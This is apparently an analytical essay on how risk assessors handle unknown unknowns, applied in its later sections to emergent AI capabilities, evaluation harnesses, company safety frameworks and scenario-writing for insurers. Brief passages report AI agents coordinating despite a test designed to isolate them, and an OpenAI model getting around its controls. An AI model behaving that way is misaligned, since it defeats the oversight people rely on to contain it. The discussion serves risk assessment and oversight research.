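| IPCC | Likelihood terms | Confidence terms and storylines | Emissions scenarios without probabilities, and conditional findings | A general mention of surprises |
| EFSA | Probabilities | Experts' probabilities, or ranges | Stated conditions | Nothing beyond the sources that assessors list |
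| Spiegelhalter and Riesch | Level 1 | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 4, if people remember the condition | Level 5 |
| Stirling | Ordinary risk assessment | Separate optimistic and pessimistic interpretations | The assumptions behind each | Questions about whether people could change course |

The IPCC's emissions scenarios are the clearest treatment of an open causal chain. Future emissions depend on what people decide, partly in response to the IPCC's reports, so the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) does not call any of its scenarios most likely. But Ha-Duong points out that no set of scenarios covers every possible future.

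The last column is the weakest. An assessor can write "there may be hazards we have not thought of" at Spiegelhalter and Riesch's fifth level, but that is true of every product, so a reader learns nothing about the one being assessed. The warning that the chair of Britain's committee on releases of modified organisms refused to give ministers had the same weakness.

### Signs that there is more to find

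The objection fails if the agency can say that surprises are more likely, or would be worse, in one case than in another. The IPCC already says with high confidence that low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes become more probable as the planet warms, although it can't say how probable many of them are.

For technologies, the European Environment Agency and Wynne suggest several signs of possible unknown hazards. Novelty matters because nobody has had time to notice slow effects. Speed of introduction matters for the same reason, and also because it determines how many people a hazard reaches before anyone finds it. Suppose a product harms its users only after five years. If the manufacturer sells it to a million people in that time instead of 1,000, a thousand times as many people are at risk when the first cases appear.

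A substance's persistence affects how long its damage continues after discovery. Suppose a factory releases the same amount of a substance every year for ten years before a government bans it. If half of any release breaks down within a month, about 1 per cent of the total remains on the day of the ban, compared with about 85 per cent if the half-life is 20 years. The calculation is the same whatever harm the substance turns out to do.

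The last two items on the list are reach and irreversibility. Researchers can compare an affected valley with unaffected ones, but once a gas has spread through the whole atmosphere, they have no unaffected place to use for comparison. Some changes, such as antibiotic resistance in bacteria or the collapse of a fish stock, are permanent in practice.

Only novelty and speed give a reason to expect an undiscovered hazard. The other signs, like the Augsburg group's indicators, concern only how bad it could be. Similarly, the Agency claims only that screening out chemicals that last and build up in living things would make future surprises smaller. It is more cautious about treating obvious short-term poisoning as a sign of slower harm. Such poisoning came decades before the discovery of slower harm from asbestos and benzene, but there was no such warning for CFCs or BSE.

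An agency could therefore replace the universal sentence with something like: "Nobody has used this class of chemical outdoors before. Half of it remains in soil after 20 years. Our longest test lasted two years." An official can check each statement, and they would be false of many other weedkillers.

### What can the minister do with it?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why such statements matter early. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Better prediction can't fully solve this dilemma, so he recommended choosing technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and fix cheaply.

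For the weedkiller, the minister could license it in one region for five years and require the manufacturer to keep older products on sale. She could also pay for monitoring. Critics call general monitoring expensive and unfocused, and the Agency admits that scientists found the ozone hole during research with another purpose. But the signs make monitoring more focused. If a product lasts in soil, monitoring teams can sample the soil and the animals that live in it. Surveys done before the first sale would help them recognise a change.

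Stirling and Wynne both recommend diversity as another response. Suppose that two weedkillers each have a 5 per cent chance of a hidden hazard that would force their withdrawal. A country that uses only one has a 5 per cent chance of losing its whole supply. If it uses both equally and their hazards are independent, the chance that at least one fails rises to 9.75 per cent, but the chance of losing the whole supply falls to 0.25 per cent. Most of this advantage disappears if both products share the same chemistry, because a single discovery could force the withdrawal of both.

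### Does precaution forbid everything?

These measures are forms of precaution, the policy of acting against a possible harm before there is proof of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of this policy is useless because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. If regulators must block anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe, they must block genetically modified crops, which might damage ecosystems. But a ban might deprive poor people of cheaper or more nutritious food, so they must block the ban too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice only some of the dangers, usually those of the new technology rather than the old one.

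His objection is stronger when the harm is unnamed, because anyone can imagine such a harm for any option. Hoeing by hand might also have effects that nobody has thought of.

The reply is to compare options instead of asking whether each is safe. Wynne would always have an innovation assessed against other ways to meet the same need, and the Agency's seventh lesson is similar. Hoeing may have unknown harms, but people have hoed for thousands of years, and a farmer can stop tomorrow without leaving anything in the soil. The unknown harms of the two options do not cancel out, because the options differ in how long they have been used and how easily they can be reversed.

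The Agency also lets the standard of proof vary, from "scientifically based suspicion" to "beyond reasonable doubt", depending on the consequences of a mistake in either direction. It explicitly rejects blanket opposition to innovation. Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle, under which uncertainty does not justify ignoring a danger, so he and the Agency disagree less than their language suggests.

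CFCs are a hard test for the comparative approach, because they replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Banning them in the 1930s because they were new and persistent would have meant more deaths from leaking refrigerators. But an assessor who compared uses could have allowed them in sealed cooling systems and refused them for spray cans, where all the gas escapes and other propellants were possible, without knowing about their effect on ozone. This would have caused some inconvenience for a benefit that nobody could have demonstrated at the time, and with most persistent chemicals the same caution might never have brought a benefit.

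### Do people stop trusting experts who admit uncertainty?

Many officials have a more practical worry, that uncertainty terrifies the public. According to Wynne, scientists typically say they have to keep it in the background for this reason. He answers that social research shows people deal with unexpected hazards every day without panicking.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They had 5,780 participants in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly or not at all. A vague verbal statement that the true number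 might be higher or lower reduced trust somewhat more.

Withholding bad news can also reduce trust. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine to more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, and gave the main result in their title, *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) found that British readers trusted a balanced message about nuclear power more than a persuasive one, but the persuasive one produced more support for nuclear power. An official who cares more about approval than trust may therefore still have a motive to leave out the uncertainties.

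Most of this research concerns known unknowns, and the results depend on the type of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice's *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) found that margins of error usually had neutral or positive effects, while disagreement among experts often had negative ones. This fits Smithson's finding that people dislike conflicting sources more than vague ones, and it poses a problem for Stirling's plural advice.

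Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test of a statement about ignorance in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. They gave a national sample of Americans a forecast of sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists. The gain disappeared when the message also said that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

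Storm surges are a named hazard, so the experiment does not show how people would react to a warning about something nobody can name. It suggests that the reassuring results for numerical ranges may not apply to such warnings. In the Lancaster research on modified crops, people wanted to know who would deal with a surprise. An agency could follow its warning with that information, but none of these experiments tested whether doing so would restore the lost trust.

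## Are unanticipated AI capabilities unknown unknowns?

AI assessors often have to warn about things they can't name, because companies train AI models without knowing everything the models will be able to do. Most of these models are large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To train one, developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a huge collection of text well. They call the measure of its remaining error "loss".

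Loss falls smoothly as models get larger and are trained with more text and computation. Developers can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. But an assessor can't tell from the loss alone whether the model will be able to add numbers, write a working program or help somebody break into a computer. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether anyone can predict these abilities.

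### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion.

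Developers have sometimes misjudged why a model failed. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later built PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, which did better than chance.

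The model size at which an ability appears also varies. On 14 tests, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because Google had used better training data. The claim that an ability appears at 100 billion parameters is therefore conditional knowledge, like the leak rate of valves that somebody inspects every month.

Wei and colleagues also cautioned that many of the tests in their examples gave credit only for a perfect answer, which could hide gradual improvement. On six of the tests, they found that small models' loss was improving while their scores stayed near chance. They did not think this explained the jumps or helped predict when one would come.

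### Ten tokens in a row

The best-known challenge to the idea of emergent abilities is the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most sharp jumps in performance result from researchers' choice of score. According to Quanta Magazine, Rylan Schaeffer, a graduate student at Stanford, had noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with how people measured it.

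Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability of a perfect answer is p¹⁰, and the average number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p):

| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 0.2 |

A researcher who counts perfect answers sees one model that rarely succeeds at the task, then another that often does. If she counts the wrong tokens in those same answers, she sees steady improvement.

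Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to size by assuming that loss follows a power law. For a model with N parameters:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so p rises smoothly with the number of parameters, without a jump at any particular size. If α is −0.5, for example, raising p from 0.70 to 0.90 takes about 11 times as many parameters, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 multiplies the number by about another 27.

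Small tests make the jump look sharper. With p at 0.5, the model would give a perfect answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 91 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models they tried beat chance. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92 per cent of other researchers' claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on one of two scores that give no partial credit.

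They admit that errors are not really independent, which limits what p can predict. With p at 0.90, a model could get every answer wrong if each contained one wrong token, or 90 per cent right if all the errors fell in a tenth of the answers. The formula's 35 per cent is one possibility between these extremes. An assessor therefore needs to know how errors are distributed across answers as well as the accuracy per token.

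The all-or-nothing score may also be what matters to her. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so somebody who wants a model to write a harmful program needs the whole answer to be right. For that person, the rise from 3 to 82 per cent is a real change in what the model can do, even though the underlying errors declined smoothly.

Some jumps in performance appear even when the score is continuous or gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large sets of exam questions began to improve only once a model's loss fell below a certain level. This was still true when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which changes continuously. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where scores with partial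 credit jumped, such as translation from French and one kind of arithmetic. Another survey, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), notes that claims of emergence also assume that a model has not memorised the answers, and concludes that nobody has conclusively verified this assumption.

### The part that luck plays

Developers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. A model's parameters start at random values, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, varying only the seed among those of the same size, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they were trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could and those that could not, with few in between.

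To get a similar result with ordinary language models, the researchers replaced the weights in the last layers of an existing model with random numbers 80 times and retrained each version on news and exam questions. With 0.5 billion parameters, some versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required form, while others did at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 versions learned to answer. The smaller models still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the split was not caused by the scoring method.

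Suppose that a model's chance of learning a skill is 10 per cent at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 90 per cent at the largest. If a company trains one model of each size, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the skill will first appear at the middle size, and the same chance that it will appear only at the largest. Either way the company sees a sudden jump, even though the probability of learning the skill rises steadily with size. The jump is real for the models the company trained, but it could have come at a different size with another random seed.

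Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that the same kind of luck affects when a capability appears. They compared ten versions of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some small versions never learned to do this. The others learned abruptly, at widely varying points in training, and the larger ones learned earlier on average. The change came when parts of the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version saved just before the change, it could immediately do most of the task.

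### How much can developers predict?

Small models' results predict larger models' scores on some tests but not others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes instead that test scores follow a simple curve as developers use more computation.

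Both could be right about the models and tests they studied. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used the same test of common-sense questions and found an irregular trend in one and a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A developer who reads that scores on this test are predictable therefore needs to know how the researchers ran the test.

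Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high the best models score for a given amount of training computation. They fitted a curve that 98 per cent of the models in one period stayed below, then checked it against models from the next period. The curve held to within about two percentage points on four of six tests. On difficult mathematics, later models exceeded it more often than expected. The researchers tested the curve only at amounts of computation that the earlier models had covered, so the results are evidence about newer models but not about models trained with more computation.

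The abilities that most worry assessors are the hardest to forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most existing methods need either a family of models of several sizes or scores that are already well above zero. A method that needs scores like these can't predict when a model will first succeed at a task that every current model fails. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from other models' training histories, and reports that the network predicted accuracy on 66 tests 44 per cent better than one standard type of curve. But the network also needs results from earlier in the training of the model being forecast.

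The most exact forecasts come from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which predicted when very small models would learn to continue a repeated sequence. One component of the model first learns to look back at the previous token, and in 30 models this happened a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared. Howe then fixed a rule that forecast a 300-step window in which the ability would appear, and the rule was right for 19 of 20 new models in two new settings.

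Howe then built an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason. His alarm went off for all ten models that he had prevented from learning the ability. A second rule, which also required an early sign in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms in either type of language. He limits his claims to small models and to named abilities whose precursors researchers already understand. His warning also comes during training, after the developer has decided to build the model.

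All these studies concern abilities that somebody had already written a test for. Someone had to think of testing arithmetic and write the questions before BIG-Bench's scores could surprise anyone. In this sense, nearly the whole dispute about emergence is about known unknowns.

### Three surprises from 2026

Wynne's distinction between uncertainty, indeterminacy and ignorance helps to sort three recent cases.

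The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about AI, reported a median forecast of 14 per cent for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Models reached 33 per cent. This was uncertainty rather than an unknown unknown, since the forecasters knew the test and that the score would lie between 0 and 100. They could have given a range instead of a single figure, and readers could later have checked it against the result.

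One low forecast doesn't prove that the forecasters were biased. Ten low forecasts would be much better evidence, because if the ten medians were fair and independent, the chance that all ten results would exceed them is about one in 1,000. Even then, the misses might not be independent, because the results all come from the same few models.

Ignorance can also cause a poor forecast. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training method could push scores above their curve. A forecaster might know exactly which score she is predicting without ever having thought of the method that will raise it. Similarly, ozone depletion was a known risk, but the Antarctic ozone hole was a surprise.

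A model's score can also depend heavily on how it is tested. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments. Software called a "harness" presents each situation to the model and carries out its choices. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing which information stays available to the model.

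Each figure describes Astra's ability conditionally, in the form "if C, then F", where C includes the harness. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing companies' models, which is sensible because the software is the same for every model. But that figure alone would badly mislead an assessor who wants to know what users could achieve with Astra.

Reporting both scores makes the condition clear, but part of the causal chain is still unknown because nobody knows what harness people will build next year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other software. More runs with the standard harness would give a more precise score for that harness, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how people will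 use the system.

The third case looks more like ignorance. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer as well as write text) had coordinated with one another in an OpenAI test that was supposed to keep them isolated. People who examined one agent at a time could not have seen this behaviour.

But researchers had already described the general danger, so some people knew to ask about groups of agents. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warned that AI systems can interact in ways that are hard to predict by studying each one alone, and cited earlier work on the subject. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, mentioned a test that had revealed herding, where agents follow one another.

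None of these descriptions specifies that agents would find a way to work together in a test meant to isolate them. Somebody may have predicted this without publishing it, so the absence of a written warning would not show that nobody foresaw it. If somebody knew and the test's designers did not, the European Environment Agency would call the designers' ignorance institutional rather than societal.

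The case also involves a condition that did not hold, because a result from an isolated agent applies only if the agent is isolated, and these agents were not. Britain's experts on BSE made a similar mistake about slaughterhouses. Even without foreseeing what the agents would do together, a reviewer could have asked whether they were separate.

### Does writing "unexpected capabilities" make them known?

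Developers could reply that no capability can now be an unknown unknown, because risk assessments already name "unexpected capabilities" as a gap. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, list "capability jumps" among the known unknowns and keep a separate category for unknown unknowns.

The reply confuses knowing that something is missing with knowing of a particular thing that it is missing. Let U(x) mean "x is a capability missing from the list", and let K mean "the assessor knows that". The two claims are:

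- K(∃x U(x)): she knows that some capability is missing.
- ∃x K(U(x)): there is some capability that she knows is missing.

The second does not follow from the first. You can know that some ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one.

Writing down a category that includes an event is not enough to make the event a known risk. If it were, an assessor could eliminate unknown unknowns by adding "anything else" to the list, and an assessor in 1960 could have counted ozone loss as known by writing "CFCs may have unexpected effects". Requiring an exact description would be too strict, because nobody predicts every detail of an event. Almost every accident would then be an unknown unknown, even a tank bursting in the way engineers expected, if they had not predicted the day.

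It is more useful to ask what an assessor can do with the name she has. For the coordinating agents, names of increasing detail would help her in different ways:

| What she has written | What she can do | What she still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| "The model may have unexpected capabilities." | Release it in stages, keep records, and decide who can withdraw it | Choose a test for the capability |
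| "Agents may coordinate with one another." | Test agents in groups and look for contact between them | Say how they would do it |
| "Agents in separate tests may exchange messages." | Check the separation, block the contact and count attempts | Rule out other forms of coordination |

Knowing just the name in the middle row makes a large difference to what an assessor can find. She could run a single agent 10,000 times without learning how agents behave together. If she runs agents in groups, and they coordinate in 1 per cent of runs, she has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing coordination at least once in 300 independent runs (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), assuming she would recognise it.

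*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that if researchers studying how models develop could find the level of loss at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear, they could turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". But strategic planning is already a named ability. Knowing its threshold would be valuable because it would reduce uncertainty about when the ability will appear, but it would not help with an ability that nobody has described.

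To identify specific capabilities that might emerge, an assessor can start with tasks that current models fail. Wei and colleagues call such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence" and list dozens from BIG-Bench, including chess and difficult mathematics. The assessor can test every new model on these tasks. But the list will still contain only tasks that somebody thought worth testing, and Wei and colleagues concede that people probably don't know everything the models can already do.

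One of their own examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers found that this improved reasoning only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. They had to think of the technique before they could discover the improvement, but they did not have to retrain the models. Someone who had tested one of those models with ordinary questions could have reported its score correctly and still underestimated what it could do. An assessment can therefore go out of date when users find a better way to prompt the model, even if the developer never changes it.

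## How do AI risk assessments handle risks that are on no list?

AI risk assessors readily admit that their lists of risks are incomplete. They less often explain how they looked for missing ones, or what would have to stay true for their findings to hold.

### Gaps with names and gaps without

Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave guidance on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report sorts AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" effects on society, such as lost jobs. It says these categories "are not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

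AI risk assessments also describe specific gaps in the evidence. For example, researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will have certain capabilities, and they know little about how much AI could speed up its own development. These are known unknowns, and a government could fund research into each of them. It could do much less with the general warning about unpredictable capabilities. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes a similarly broad statement, that the gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim".

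Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They call all four plausible and don't rank them by probability, much as the IPCC treats its emissions scenarios. The scenarios cover almost any speed of progress, but they all measure it in abilities that people already discuss, such as memory, learning on the job and handling physical tasks. A new kind of ability could emerge at any of the four speeds without appearing in any of the scenarios.

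The 2026 International AI Safety Report deliberately leaves out some risks. The previous edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but this one concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues explain this choice and say their work should complement broader assessments, including those of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This satisfies Wynne's rule that an institution may leave out a public concern if it gives reasons.

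The findings also rest on evidence published before December 2025. From that evidence, the authors concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a later assessment, cites an incident in which an OpenAI model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. The incident is a good reason to re-examine the earlier conclusion, but it does not refute it, because that conclusion was about a more extreme loss of control.

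The World Internet Conference's paper divides the risks into five areas and describes the evidence and severity separately for each, so readers can see that the evidence for catastrophic risks is limited even though the consequences could be severe. None of the five areas is for unlisted harms. The paper sets priorities by how urgent a risk is, how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether it could be reversed, which nobody can judge for a harm that hasn't been described.

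One of their charts could also hide new kinds of harm. It classifies incidents from news reports by type of harm, and leaves out any type that makes up 0.5 per cent or less of the total. With 10,000 labels in total, a type of harm reported 50 times would not appear. This makes the chart easier to read, but the rare types are the most useful for estimating how much is still missing. The Good–Turing method, for example, relies on the types that have come up exactly once.

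### What have the companies promised?

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, 25 if it gives limited information, and 100 only if its treatment is exemplary. One or two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

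The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally:

Overall score = (identification + analysis + treatment + governance) / 4

Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or about 34 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The four scores count equally, so a company could do nothing to identify risks and still score 75 per cent overall.

One criterion was whether a company commits to looking for previously unknown risks. No company scored above 10 per cent on it, and most scored 0. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve companies described a process for finding a kind of risk not already on its list.

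A company that scored 0 may still look for risks that are on no list. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promised in their frameworks. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but they gave it no credit because they couldn't tell whether the company still did it. That is a fair way to score promises, but the results could understate what companies do. They could also overstate it, since xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results promised in its framework.

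On most criteria, a company could improve by copying a competitor. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Copying would hardly help with unknown risks, because the best existing answer on that criterion scores at most 10 per cent.

The rules for adding a risk to the list may exclude risks that are still poorly understood. Between them, OpenAI and Meta require a risk to be, among other things, plausible, measurable and severe. Nobody can measure a risk before somebody has described it, so a company that requires risks to be measurable needs a separate process for those at an earlier stage. Cohere left out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because the studies of it were "limited in their methodological maturity". Research that is too immature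 to support a precise probability is still a poor reason to stop investigating, as British officials found when they took the lack of finished studies on BSE as reassurance.

The law may discourage companies from promising more. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to search for unknown risks could therefore be fined for breaking that promise, a risk it can avoid by not making the promise. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring every company to search for unknown risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI moves toward this, since companies that sign it must send regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

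Companies also keep changing their frameworks. Anthropic published a new version in February 2026, after the scoring had ended, so its score of 34 per cent applies to the version of May 2025. xAI removed specific capability thresholds that were in an earlier draft of its framework from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had become weaker without a clear explanation.

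Their employer, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. This is a conflict of interest, but they disclose it and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check whether they were too generous.

### A box for unknown unknowns

Wisakanto and colleagues do reserve a place for unknown unknowns. Their method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, to AI. It includes a matrix that sorts risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them:

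| Category | Example | What assessors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | A system exploits a flaw in its scoring rule in a predictable way | Measure it |
| Unknown known | Standard tests miss an unusual case that existing theory covers | Review assumptions and monitor the system in use |
| Known unknown | Capabilities may jump suddenly | Write scenarios and run simulations |
| Unknown unknown | An unforeseen combination of factors causes a new type of failure | Explore ways the system could fail, and repeat the assessment |

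This resembles the grid that Bammer and Smithson adapted from Kerwin, but they use "unknown knowns" to mean tacit knowledge, like a jazz musician's. Here the term means a blind spot in the tests that an expert could have pointed out.

An assessor can't put any particular risk in the last row, but the row is still a reason to set aside time for exploring. Wisakanto and colleagues also sensibly recommend leaving an ample buffer in the estimated risk, but it is hard to know how large the buffer should be. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 percentage points apart, so a buffer of ten points on the lower score would have been far too small.

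Assessors search for missing risks by working through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and "affordances" (what its tools and permissions let it do). For each item, they ask what harm could follow and trace the causes and effects from the system to society. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

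Checking capabilities in pairs can reveal dangerous combinations that testing one capability at a time would miss. A system with 20 capabilities has 190 pairs, and a checklist makes it harder to ignore the ones that seem uninteresting. But it won't reveal a capability that is missing from the taxonomy, and assessors can still wrongly dismiss a pair they examine.

The matrix has no place for indeterminacy. Suppose that a chatbot refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests when its safety filter is on and 60 per cent when it is off. The company has measured both figures and understands them, so they are known knowns. It then sells the chatbot to businesses that can switch off the filter. If s is the share of requests that reach a chatbot without the filter, the overall refusal rate is:

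R = 0.99(1 − s) + 0.60s

If s is 0.3, the rate is about 87 per cent. The company could not find out what s will be by testing the chatbot more, because s depends on its customers.

An assessor who thinks of this could file s under known unknowns, next to sudden jumps in capability. But the company can control s by making the filter compulsory, whereas no such rule would prevent a jump in capability. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this elsewhere by noting that even known risks vary with context and requiring assessors to write down their assumptions. The full assessment would therefore include the condition "the filter is on", but a reader who saw only the matrix would miss it.

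### Disaster stories for underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose to find missing risks by writing stories. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Writers try to move events from the third group to the second, so that somebody can estimate their probability and cost before they happen.

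The idea comes from an American insurance programme for terrorism. In one exercise, officials asked insurers to imagine a kind of attack that had never happened, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. They specified the explosive, the wind and the area the caesium would contaminate. Each insurer then estimated what it would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

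For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and update their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a new figure for that type of risk.
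5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, and the stories to include causes and possible countermeasures. In one version, the story must include an earlier action by a person or machine that, if done differently, would have prevented the disaster. A regulator can act on such a story, but not on a bare probability for "something else".

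Their calculation starts from a standard insurance model. If N catastrophes happen in a period and the i-th one costs Zᵢ, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The average yearly loss is the average number of catastrophes a year multiplied by their average cost. Suppose the types of AI accident already on record happen once every ten years and cost £2 billion each. An insurer who relied only on history would expect to lose £0.2 billion a year. If writers then describe an attack on the power grid, and underwriters expect one every 100 years at a cost of £50 billion, the expected yearly loss rises by £0.5 billion to £0.7 billion. This total still excludes risks that nobody has imagined, so it is a minimum if the other estimates are right.

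The stories' precision makes losses easier to estimate but probabilities harder. An insurer can look up which of its customers have offices near that corner in Atlanta. But the probability of that exact bomb on that exact Tuesday is practically zero, so underwriters would need to estimate the probability of "something like it", and the story doesn't define how similar an event must be to count. The American exercise avoids this problem because it covers only losses.

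The agency must also avoid counting the same risk twice. Suppose one story describes an attack on a city's trains, another describes an attack on its buses, and each has a 1 per cent chance of coming true in a given year. If there is a 0.8 per cent chance of an attack on both, the chance of at least one is 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2 per cent, not 2. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that analysts can add up the probabilities of events only if the events don't overlap, but it is hard to keep long stories from overlapping.

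They hope that detailed stories will reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, because a vague disaster may seem less likely once somebody has to explain each step. But an agency that published ten stories about biological weapons and one about the power grid might also make the weapons seem more likely, just as splitting a branch made it seem more likely in the fault-tree experiments.

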